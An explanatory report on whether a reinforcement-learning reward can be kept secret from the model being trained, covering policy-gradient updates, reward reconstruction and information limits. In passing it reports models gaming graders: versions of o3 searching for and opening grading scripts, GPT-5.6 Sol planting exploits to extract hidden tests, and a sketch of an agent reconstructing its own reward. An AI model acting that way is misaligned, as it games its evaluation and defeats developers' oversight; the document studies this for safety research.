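# Why a training reward cannot be kept secret from the learner

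## What would it mean to keep a training reward secret?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and a training program changes the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a coding model might be trained this way to write a function that turns a date into a day of the week. After each attempt, a separate program runs four tests on the function, one of which uses 29 February. The score is the share of tests that the function passes. The model never sees the testing program or the tests.

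Designers may want to keep a reward secret to prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring procedure to score well without doing what the designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists "adversarial blinding" as a possible defence. It suggests that blinding a model to certain variables might keep it from understanding how its reward is produced, and so make the reward hard to hack.

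Real training runs can look much like the date example. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The model reads a specification, works until it decides it is done, and only then do the checks run. It never sees the ones that grade the behaviour the specification asks for. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 such checks scores 0.25. On the 1,000 tasks that involve changing existing software, a further set of tests guards what already worked, and an attempt that satisfies all 12 new checks but breaks a single old behaviour scores zero. (Some of the guarding tests come with the software, so those are no secret.)

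### The vocabulary

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, plus a fixed procedure for computing with them. When the model is given the text of a task, its weights determine how probable each possible answer is. A rule that gives each possible action or answer a probability is called a policy, and a model can be seen as one. Early on, the date model's policy might have a one in four chance of producing a function that handles 29 February correctly.

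The reward is the number an attempt receives, which the training program uses to change the learner's weights. An episode is one attempt with its reward. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the two common kinds of grader for language models: a second model trained to predict human preferences, or a check against something verifiable, such as unit tests for code. A person can also be a grader.

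The training program uses a batch of scored attempts to estimate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the policy's average reward. It then moves the weights slightly in that direction, which is called an update. The run by Mehta and colleagues consisted of 216 updates, each from 64 attempts. The learner is the model whose weights change. Unlike a training reward, the results of a held-out test never change the weights of the model that takes it.

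### Four things a designer might hide

"Keeping the reward secret" can mean several things, and they are not equally hard.

The designer might hide the score of one attempt from the model. The date model's function gets 0.75, but that number never appears in any text the model reads. The Kimi run worked this way, with the checks running after the attempt had ended. Hiding the score is useful because a model that could see it might keep resubmitting until it went up. But the training program still receives the score and uses it to update the model.

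The designer might instead hide the rule that connects behaviour with reward, such as a rule that functions lose a quarter of the marks if they mishandle 29 February. This secret matters most for reward hacking, because the gaps a learner could exploit are part of the rule.

The grader's code, or its prompt if the grader is a language model, is distinct from the scoring rule it implements, since two test files can look entirely different and still score every function alike. Keeping the code secret is useful because a model that could read the four tests could return the four expected answers without computing anything. Mehta and colleagues say that their hidden graders prevent the model from coding against visible cases. When this secret gets out, it is usually through an ordinary leak. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports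 that some intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 frequently searched for the grading script and opened it. It also cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Better isolation of the grader can prevent leaks like these.

Last, keeping the reward secret could mean hiding the fact that the learner is being graded at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has evidence that this is already hard to do. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In some coding environments, the text often indicated that the model recognized a grader would assess its work, though the model's own output mostly didn't mention this. The rate rose over training and was low in transcripts of real use. The tool can invent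 things, but a second method based on simpler probes agreed with it. The researchers studied a version of the model that differs from the released one.

A designer can lose any one of these secrets and still keep others. A model may recognize that it is being graded without knowing what the grader rewards. More relevant here, the model can learn the rule even if the code is perfectly secure.

### Three senses of "finding out"

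Whether the rule gets out depends on what one counts as finding out. There are at least three candidates.

The learner's weights *depend* on the rule if changing only the rule would have produced different weights. This describes how the weights were produced and doesn't by itself imply anything about what the model can do.

The learner's behaviour *fits* the rule to the extent that its policy gives high probability to attempts the rule scores highly. Anyone with access to the grader can measure this by sampling attempts and scoring them.

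A learner represents the rule, or the grader, when it has some internal stand-in for it that guides its behaviour. The learner may be able to put this stand-in into words, but the mostly unspoken awareness in Anthropic's models suggests that a model can have one without being able to state it. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it goes further and conditions its behaviour on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

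Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reliably take high-reward actions without any internal concept of reward. The date model, for example, may simply have learned to account for leap years when it writes code.

In an experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a model learned to act on preferences before it could report them well. The researchers invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences over five attributes of a product, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise relative to its price. Because the preferences were random, the model could not guess them from common sense. The training data showed which of two products a character chose, but never stated the preferences. The researchers then inferred from the model's own choices which preferences it was acting on, and separately asked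 it to report them as numbers. This method comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which found that models could give such reports fairly well. Early in training, the preferences behind the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the true ones, while its reports correlated only 0.25 with the preferences behind its choices. Later the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

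So the model acted on an unstated rule well before it could describe that rule. This is good evidence that fitting a rule is different from representing it. But the model learned from the correct choices themselves, whereas a reward would only have scored the choices it made, so the experiment is weak evidence about how soon either would appear under reinforcement learning.

### The argument

With those distinctions in hand, the case against secrecy is short.

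1. An update depends on the reward.
2. Updates make higher-scored behaviour more likely.
3. Repeated many times, updates fit the learner's behaviour to the rule wherever the grader applied it. So hiding the rule does not stop the learner from learning it.
4. A measure with no path to the weights, either directly or through the developers' choices, leaves no trace in them.

It follows that secrecy can protect only measures of the kind in premise 4. Protecting a measure means that a good result on it still means what it did before.

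Premise 1 is close to a definition, and the date model illustrates it. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, as it did for each task in the Kimi run. Two of the functions handle 29 February and score 1, while the other six fail that test and score 0.75. The average is a little over 0.81, and the update depends on how far each score is above or below it. Now suppose the leap-day test is deleted from the secret file. All eight functions pass the remaining three tests and score 1, and in the method that Mehta and colleagues used, a group of equal scores contributes nothing to the update. The model and its attempts are the same in both cases, but the resulting weights differ because the secret file differs. Premise 1 supports only the claim that the weights depend on the file in this way.

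Premise 2 gives the direction of the change, and it is the textbook account of the method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the classic REINFORCE algorithm as changing the weights to make an attempt more likely when its total reward is positive. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise describes the probability of high-return actions going up and that of low-return actions going down. For the date model, the two functions that handle leap days become somewhat more probable and the other six somewhat less, which is a first small step towards fit. The model does not need to read a test or a score for this to happen, so keeping text away from it would not interrupt the process.

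Premise 3 introduces fit proper and, unlike the first two, is partly an empirical claim. It holds only if the learner at least sometimes does the thing that the rule scores differently. The Kimi run gives it some support. One task required default parameter values to work in both anonymous and named functions. Before training, the model built a solution for the anonymous form, tested only that form, and failed. After training, it started from the named example in the specification and then tried a series of other variants. Mehta and colleagues connect this change to the hidden graders, reasoning that a model that tests everything the specification asks for catches more of its own errors and so scores higher. That reading is plausible, but they drew their cases from tasks that the trained model newly solved, and they did not train a comparison model under a different rule.

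A better example is a rule that nobody meant to set. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality option in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Even the reward's designers did not know about this rule, so it was about as secret as a rule can be, yet the models' behaviour came to fit it. The habit also appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this to transfer from the Nerdy training, and adds that it had reused some of the models' creature-filled outputs as training data, which would have strengthened the habit.

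Premises 1 to 3 describe what training is for, since someone wrote the leap-day test so that the date model would learn to handle 29 February. If the rule contained only what its designers intended, they would have little reason to hide it. They would like to hide the parts they did not intend. Suppose the leap-day test treats 29 February 1900 as a valid date, although 1900 was not a leap year. Functions that correctly reject the date now lose a quarter of their marks, and functions that treat every fourth year as a leap year get full marks. Each attempt still yields a single number, and an update cannot separate the part of that number that the designers intended from the part that they got wrong. The model therefore drifts towards the mistaken calendar, just as it would have drifted towards the right one.

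Nothing so far shows that the learner represents the reward rule. It could satisfy premises 1, 2 and 3 and still be unable to say anything true about its grader. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because a gap in the rule causes harm through the model's behaviour, whether or not the model can describe the gap.

Premise 4, the converse of premise 1, concerns dependence. Mehta and colleagues compared their model before and after training on six outside benchmarks, which are published sets of test tasks. They chose in advance which version of the model to evaluate, tuned no training settings on any benchmark, and checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task. If someone had secretly rewritten the benchmarks' tests the night before, the weights would have been the same. Without dependence, the benchmark's rule cannot have produced any fit, and the weights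 contain nothing from which the model could recover the rule.

Results can still improve. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing software, the share of tasks solved rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The rise came from whatever the benchmark has in common with the training tasks, which makes it informative. If the researchers had trained five versions and kept the one that did best on DeepSWE, the benchmark would have influenced which weights they kept. The phrase "through the developers' choices" in premise 4 excludes such cases.

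If a pupil sits one secret exam and neither she nor anyone who teaches her learns the result, the marking scheme cannot have shaped how she writes, however eccentric it is. A second pupil sits thousands of exams under one marking scheme. She never sees the scheme, but she gets each script back with a mark on it. If the examiners favour essays that open with a quotation, hers will sooner or later open with quotations, perhaps without her noticing why.

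The second pupil sees her marks and can reason about them, but the date model does neither. It is more like a pupil who never sees her marks, while someone who has them adjusts her habits a little each night as she sleeps.

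## How does an update reveal the reward?

The date model's new weights depend on a secret file of tests. The easiest way to see how much of that file someone could recover from the change in the weights is to work through a small model by hand.

Suppose a model can take only two actions, A and B, and has one weight for each, called a logit. If the logits are a and b, the probability of A is e^a / (e^a + e^b), so an action becomes more probable as its logit rises relative to the other. Both logits start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.5. A hidden grader gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B.

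### One attempt

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is each action's probability times its reward, summed over the actions:

expected reward = p(A) × r(A) + p(B) × r(B)

The rewards are fixed numbers and only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient of the expected reward is r(A) times the gradient of p(A), plus r(B) times the gradient of p(B). This is easy to compute with two actions, but a language model has too many possible answers for anyone to score them all.

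A standard identity from calculus gets around this. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p (all logarithms here are natural ones). Substituting it gives

gradient = p(A) × r(A) × ∇log p(A) + p(B) × r(B) × ∇log p(B)

where ∇ means "the gradient of". This is now an average over actions in the proportions in which the model itself takes them. So the training program can let the model act once, score that one action, and use r × ∇log p as an estimate that is right on average. Multiplying by a small step size α, the learning rate, gives the update:

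change in weights = α × r × ∇log p(action taken)

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) gives the same rule for tasks with many steps, where r is the total reward from the current step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The rule uses only the number r from the grader, so it works just as well when the grader itself is hidden.

If the model takes A, the gradient of log p(A) is 1 − p(A) = 0.5 for A's logit and −p(B) = −0.5 for B's. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the logits change by +0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of A rises to about 0.525. If the model takes B instead, the reward is 0 and the logits don't change.

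The same equation can be solved for the reward. Someone who sees A's logit rise by 0.05, and who knows the learning rate and the old probabilities, can divide 0.05 by 0.1 × 0.5 to get 1, the hidden reward. If the reward had been 0.3, the logit would have risen by 0.015, and the same division would have given 0.3. If an attempt at B leaves the weights unchanged, B's reward must be 0, because any other reward would have changed them.

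Zheng and colleagues put this dependence to practical use. They add a learned reward to the one that defines the task, solely to influence how the policy's weights change. After each update, their program computes how the new weights would have differed under a slightly different added reward, then adjusts the added reward so that the policy does better at the actual task. (In the two-action model, the corresponding effect is a 0.05 increase in A's logit for each extra unit of reward for A.) The method improved performance in most of the video games and simulated robot tasks they tried. It could not have worked if the details of the reward did not affect the weights.

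Real updates combine many attempts, 64 at a time in the Kimi run. That makes the algebra longer but does not hide much. The update is a sum of 64 gradients, each multiplied by a number that depends on its attempt's score. A language model has billions of weights, so an observer who has the attempts and both sets of weights has billions of equations for 64 unknowns. Unless some of the gradients are combinations of others, there is one solution. (Practical training programs also rescale and clip their updates, and an observer would have to know how.)

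Methods that compare each score with the group's average do remove some information about the reward. In the date model's group of eight, the two functions that handle 29 February get a multiplier of +0.1875 and the other six get −0.0625. An observer can work out that the two functions scored 0.25 more than the rest, but not whether the scores were 1 and 0.75 or 0.5 and 0.25. That difference is still enough to start guessing at the secret test, because comparing the two functions with the other six makes the leap day an obvious candidate.

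A single update can reveal even more in ordinary supervised learning, where each training example comes with its correct answer. *iDLG* (2020) deals with groups that train a model together and share gradients to keep their data private. In the gradient for a single example, the part for the correct label has the opposite sign from all the others, so anyone who receives the gradient can read off the label. A label identifies the right answer among all the possible ones, whereas a reward grades only the answer the model gave, so an update after A contains nothing about what B would have earned.

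### From scores to a rule

So far the observer has recovered the scores of particular attempts. A rule also covers attempts nobody has made yet, so the observer has to assume something about the rule's form to infer it from those scores.

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward from behaviour, usually that of an expert who has finished learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020), an observer instead watches a learner while it is still improving. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For the date model, the features might be "handles leap days" and "handles ordinary dates", and the secret coefficients, ω, would be how many marks each one earns.

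Any policy produces each feature in some expected amount, and the expected reward is the sum of those amounts times their coefficients. The coefficients are constants, so the gradient is a sum of the same kind. Let M be a table with one column per feature, where each column is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to produce more of that feature. Then

expected gradient = M × ω

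Doubling a coefficient doubles its column's share of the gradient. In other words, the gradient is linear in the secret, and linear problems are easy to invert. If the observer sees the weights change by Δₜ at update t, with learning rate αₜ and table Mₜ, then Δₜ should equal αₜMₜω. The observer looks for the ω that makes the squared mismatch, added up over all the updates, as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares, and the answer has a closed form:

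ω̂ = (Σ αₜ² MₜᵀMₜ)⁻¹ (Σ αₜ MₜᵀΔₜ)

This works only if the inverse exists. Ramponi and colleagues guarantee that it does by requiring the summed table Σ αₜMₜ to have full rank, meaning no column is a linear combination of the others.

The two-action model shows what goes wrong when the condition fails. If the features are "chose A" and "chose B", their columns at even odds are (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), so the second is the negative of the first. Raising both coefficients by the same amount leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the observer can recover only the difference between them from the data. The condition holds if the observer fixes B's coefficient at zero and keeps only A's column. The expected update is then (0.025, −0.025), both brackets in the formula equal 0.00125, and the estimate for A is 1, the correct value. Where the condition fails, Ramponi and colleagues add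 a penalty on large coefficients, which selects one of the rewards that fit equally well.

They first tried the method on a grid with five kinds of region, whose coefficients were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. In one test, the observer could see the policy's parameters but had to estimate M from samples of behaviour. With enough samples, it recovered the coefficients from a single update. With only five short runs per policy, the estimates were noisy and it needed several updates. In another test, the observer saw only the learner's moves, so it had to infer the policy and the learning rates as well. It still recovered the coefficients with each of four learning algorithms, including Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and doesn't follow this gradient.

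The harder tests used two simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics suite, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged hopper (Hopper). The observer watched updates 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy. Ramponi and colleagues then trained a fresh agent on the recovered reward and scored it on the true one. The recovered reward was good enough to train on in both cases, although learning was slower for the arm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies the same problem for a learner that uses the REINFORCE algorithm. In that paper, the observer again sees only behaviour but knows the learning rate.

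The main assumption in Ramponi and colleagues' method is that the observer knows which features make up the reward. The hopper's reward had two, distance covered and effort, and the observer knew both in advance. This assumption is harder to meet for OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward. An auditor who listed humour, accuracy and enthusiasm would have left out goblins, and the least-squares fit would have spread the goblins' share of the reward over whichever listed features were correlated with them.

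### Why watch the learning and not just the result?

A learner that only maximises reward ends up taking A every time, whether A is worth 1 or 0.01, as long as B is worth 0. The finished policy shows which action is better, but not by how much.

An observer can infer the missing size from the learning process. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs. The observer sees the choices but none of the payoffs. Many standard learners give up on an option sooner the worse it is, so the time at which they give up indicates how far the option falls short of the best one. For two well-known families of such learners, Guo and colleagues show how to estimate every option's payoff from a single run, with estimates that approach the true values as the run gets longer.

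They also prove that an observer can't accurately estimate the payoff of an inferior option the learner rarely tries. If the learner tries the option n times on average, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) for its payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof covers options whose payoff is either 0 or 1, with middling odds.

Some learners' choices reveal almost nothing about the payoffs. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that tries options at random for a fixed period, then permanently commits to whichever did best. Its random choices don't depend on the payoffs, and its final choice reveals only which option did best. But this hides the payoffs only from someone who sees the choices alone. The learner has to keep a running average of each option's payoffs to pick one, and anyone who could inspect those averages would learn the payoffs.

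Adding noise to the updates may not hide the reward. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tested methods that add this noise and aim to provide differential privacy, a standard guarantee that a small change in the private data will hardly change the result. They trained policies on 24 versions of a small grid game, using eight private methods and nine privacy settings, one of which had no noise, and then tried to reconstruct the rewards from each policy. The reconstruction error did not depend on the privacy setting, and they concluded that these methods fail to protect the reward.

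The flat error is better evidence that the noise didn't help than that the rewards were exposed, because the error would also be flat if the attack had worked equally badly everywhere. A more basic problem is that enough noise to hide the rule from anyone who studies the policy would also stop the policy from fitting the rule, which would defeat the purpose of the training.

### Reading the finished model

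The reward is usually easier to recover from a language model than from the learner that ends up taking A every time, because language model training often includes a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reward training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(trained probability / reference probability) over the trained model's own answers. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

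With two actions, the best trade-off takes one line of calculus. Let q be the reference probability of A and p the trained one. Moving a little probability from B to A gains r(A) − r(B) in reward. It costs β times the difference between log(p/q) and log((1−p)/(1−q)). At the optimum the gain and the cost are equal:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(p/q) − log((1−p)/(1−q))]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has moved the model from 50/50 to 90/10. The bracket is log 1.8 − log 0.2, or log 9, which is about 2.2. So A's reward must be about 0.22 higher than B's. The finished policy now reveals the size of the difference because each further shift in probability increased the penalty.

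The general version, for any number of answers y to a prompt x, is

r(x, y) = β × log(trained probability of y / reference probability of y) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, but it prevents comparisons between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", made this identity famous and used it to train models on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deriving the identity takes no assumptions about the reward, so it holds for a secret file of unit tests as well as for a model of what people like.

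The identity assumes that training has reached the optimum. In the two-action model, A has a probability of 0.525 after the single update. With β again at 0.1, the identity gives a reward difference of 0.01, but the true difference is 1. (The penalty wouldn't have altered that update, since its slope is zero where the two models coincide.) With the true rewards, the optimum would put A at about 99.995%. The identity therefore recovers from an unfinished model the reward for which its present behaviour would be optimal, which may be far from the reward in the file.

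### Does it work on real language models?

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to reconstruct a training reward from a language model's outputs. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to produce less toxic text. Then, without using that reward, they trained a new scoring function to rate non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original one. The reconstructed rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

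As a further check, they trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. On a standard set of risky prompts, the smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% before any reward training to 6.7% with the real reward and 6.2% with the reconstructed one. The larger model's rate fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.2% with the real reward and 22.3% with the reconstructed one.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers already knew that the hidden reward concerned toxicity, and they paired non-toxic text with toxic text. A scoring function trained on such pairs would learn to detect toxicity even if the model's outputs revealed little else about its reward. Several quite different reconstructions of the reward also did about equally well.

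A newer experiment avoids most of this. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-2-7B, an open model about 17 times larger, and five reward models whose scores were available to check the results against. Its method uses only answers sampled before and after reward training. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and trains a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The log-ratio identity explains why this should work. The best way to tell the two sources apart is to score each answer by how much more probable training has made it, and that score is the reward, up to its scale and the constant for each prompt.

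The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. The two ranked about one in seven pairs of answers differently. They agreed more closely on the best answers, with about 91% of the answers in one reward's top tenth also in the other's. Beigi and colleagues then used the reconstructed rewards to train new models, starting from the original model. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the models trained on the real rewards 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

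Their method could also recover unintended parts of the rule. In a setting where the reward favoured long answers, the researchers split the reconstruction into separate features and found 22 that drove the problem. These features amounted to wordy elaboration, repeated points, needless caveats and padded lists. To find them, though, the researchers needed roughly 100 to 500 answers already labelled as reward hacking, so the method is better at analysing a known flaw than at discovering a new one.

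Reading the log-ratio directly, without training a new network, is less reliable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preferences. The implicit reward is the log-ratio itself, and the explicit reward is a separate score computed from the model's internal representation of the answer. In one test, the training data ranked answers that agreed with a statement above answers that disagreed. Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly. When Razin and colleagues reworded the answers but kept their meaning, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

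Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit reward ranked the reworded answers almost exactly backwards. Different ways of agreeing share the probability available at the same place in an answer, so training that makes one more probable can make the others less probable. Because the implicit reward is a log-ratio, those others then get a low reward. The weakness is specific to wording. When the test moved to a different subject, such as from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did about as well as explicit ones, or better.

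They also trained a model on pairs of routes through a network of points, where the preferred route visits every point once and returns to its start. On new networks, the implicit reward distinguished good routes from bad ones 99.3% of the time, yet the model could not produce a single correct route. This can happen because a route whose probability rises from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion has a large log-ratio but will almost never turn up. So a model's probabilities can contain a rule that sampling its outputs would not reveal.

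Razin and colleagues' models, however, learned from ready-made pairs. Reinforcement learning would probably have achieved less, because the grader scores only what the model produces, and this model would never have produced a correct route. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about models trained on a reward. They do suggest caution about reading a log-ratio as a general statement of the rule, particularly for answers worded in ways that training didn't cover.

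### But the learner never sees its own gradient

In every calculation so far, an outside observer had the weights before and after an update, the probabilities under two models, or thousands of samples from each. The model that makes the next attempt has only the new weights, so it can't subtract the old ones. Ramponi and colleagues treat the learner and the observer as separate parties, and only the observer infers anything.

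One might object that the update reveals the reward to everyone except the learner, contrary to this report's title.

The two-action model cannot do this arithmetic itself, and it has nowhere to store the fact that A is worth 1. After the update it has just two logits, 0.05 and −0.05, and their only effect is to make it take A slightly more often. But this effect accumulates, and after about 125 such updates the model will typically take A about 95% of the time. If the hidden rewards had been reversed, it would take B instead. Hiding the grader does not prevent the rewards from shaping the model's behavior, even though the model never infers anything.

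The observer's calculation still matters because it shows what goes into the weights. In the two-action case, the observer can recover the reward exactly from the update, so the update contains more than a vague push towards better answers.

The calculation can't show that the learner could use this information for anything other than acting on it. An observer with a good reconstruction of the reward can predict how the grader would score a new kind of answer, but the learner may not be able to. Similarly, a stranger could work out what the examiners like by comparing a pupil's essays from September and June, even if the pupil had never noticed the change.

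A model could also be the observer. Many open models are available in versions from before and after reward training, and an AI agent with access to both versions of itself could sample from each and run Beigi and colleagues' procedure. It would then learn about its own reward the same way an outsider would. A developer could prevent this by withholding the earlier version, but the later version's behavior would still reflect its training.

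## What can stay hidden, and for how long?

An update can reveal a score exactly, but a score contains little information. With a pass/fail reward, each attempt can reveal at most the answer to one yes/no question about the grader. How long a rule stays hidden depends on how many such answers it takes to identify the rule, and on whether the learner ever does anything whose score depends on the hidden part.

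### Bits per episode

Information theory measures answers in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt passes with probability p, its result contains on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the attempts pass. It is only 0.08 bits when one attempt in a hundred passes, because a fail was nearly certain anyway. It is also 0.08 bits when 99 in a hundred pass.

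Suppose the grader uses one of a million equally likely rules. Each pass/fail result can at best halve the number of candidates, so identifying the rule takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. The learner therefore needs at least 20 episodes if half of its attempts pass, and at least about 250 if one in a hundred does.

These are lower bounds, and real learners may need far more episodes. Twenty are enough only if every attempt splits the remaining rules evenly, and a learner doesn't choose its attempts to do that. Suppose the secret is a six-digit code and each attempt tries one code. Each failure then eliminates only one of the million possibilities, so even a guesser who never repeats a code will need about 500,000 tries on average.

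A score with more possible values can reveal more. The date model's four tests allow five different scores, so each attempt can reveal up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The Kimi run produced 13,824 scores (216 updates of 64 attempts each). Even at one bit per score, that is almost 700 times the 20 bits in the example. But those scores were spread over 1,700 tasks, each with its own tests. The run made eight attempts at a task on each visit, so it visited each task about once on average. A quirk in one task's tests could therefore affect only about eight scores, while a quirk common to all the graders could affect thousands and would be much harder to hide.

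Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the limit from the update formula, in which the grader influences only the number that multiplies the gradient. The attempt fixes the line along which the weights move, and the grader determines only how far they move along it. If the multiplier can take B different values, the update contains at most log₂ B bits about the reward rule, however large the model is.

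This limit helps explain an experimental result from the same work. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA version had about 3 million trainable weights and learned as well as a model in which every weight could change. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes.

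These numbers have added to a debate about whether reinforcement learning is wasteful. In pretraining, a model learns to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage for each of those tokens. In reinforcement learning, a long reasoning attempt may use tens of thousands of tokens and yield a single bit of information from the reward. The amount of information per token is lowest early in training, when nearly every attempt fails.

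Yet reinforcement learning often greatly improves a model's performance on a task within a few hundred updates. This is probably because a reward concerns only success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with any particular task. A strong pretrained model may also need few bits because it can already do most of what the task requires, so training mainly has to make some of its existing behaviour more common. This seems plausible, but there is no agreed way to count how many bits a given improvement requires.

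The rate also depends on the method. *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a grader that scores every token could supply information in proportion to the length of the answer. Thinking Machines cautions that the rate of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradient methods, described in the previous section. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment might extract much more.

How long a reward can stay secret depends more on the size of the secret than on the comparison with pretraining. "Answers with goblins score higher" is a short rule, and a run with tens of thousands of episodes provides more than enough information to learn it. Designers also have a reason to avoid tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails, since it learns little from them. The remaining tasks reveal the rule fastest because the model learns it fastest from them.

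### What the scores leave open

Some facts about the reward stay hidden no matter how many episodes the learner completes.

The overall level of reward can stay hidden, at least under methods that subtract the group's average. Some methods also divide by the spread of scores within the group, which hides the scale as well. In the date model's group of eight, mishandling 29 February would then produce the same update whether the penalty was a quarter of the marks or all of them.

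A designer can also change the reward at every step without changing which policies are better. The standard way to do this is potential-based shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Here Φ, the potential, is a number that the designer attaches to each situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose a coding agent can either write its own tests before finishing or finish straight away. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 0.3 once the agent has written tests and zero at the start and the end. The agent now gains 0.3 for writing tests and loses 0.3 when it finishes, so its total is the same as it would have been without shaping.

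*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) gives the general reason. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which the policy cannot influence. If the training program uses only the episode's total, shaping like that in this example leaves every update unchanged. If the program instead credits each step with the rewards that follow it, individual updates can differ, but the differences average to zero.

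*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an observer can learn about a reward from several kinds of evidence. Someone who saw every possible episode with its exact total reward still couldn't detect shaping whose potential is zero at the start, or changes to the reward for steps that no episode can reach. Seeing only an optimal policy would reveal much less, since any reward that makes the same actions optimal would fit.

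*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that preserve the average reward of each action in each situation.

Differences like these are easy to hide but usually not worth hiding, because a detail that never affects which policy is better gives the learner nothing to exploit. The exception is when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and one rule gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, while another gives 0 for success and 1 for failure. Both average 0.5, so the learner can't tell from the finished policy which rule trained it, although it could tell from the individual scores. In an environment where the action succeeds 90% of the time, the first rule averages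 0.9 and the second 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a disagreement can be arbitrarily large wherever the two environments' odds differ.

The scores also can't show which of two rules is in force if the rules agree on every case the grader has scored. Suppose all the dates in the date model's tests fall between 1901 and 2099. The full calendar and a calendar that treats every fourth year as a leap year agree throughout that period, so a grader using either one will give every function the same score, and the updates will be identical too. The model may learn either calendar, depending on which one its earlier training favoured, and the scores would not correct it. One test about 29 February 1900 would separate the two rules, provided that some of the model's functions accept that date and others reject it.

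### Behaviour that never turns up

The easiest part of a rule to keep secret is the part about things the learner never does. Suppose a coding agent has a one in a million chance of deleting the user's backups in any given episode, and that the grader would deduct 1,000 points for it. Over 100,000 episodes, the chance that this never happens is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

So about nine in ten training runs would contain no deletion. In those runs, the weights would have come out the same whether the penalty was 1 point, a million points, or even a bonus.

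Raising the penalty for a deletion makes the update larger in the rare run that contains one, but it doesn't make such runs more common, so it can't make up for their rarity. The expected gradient includes the penalty, multiplied by its one-in-a-million chance, but this is an average over all the runs that might have happened, and the learner goes through only one of them.

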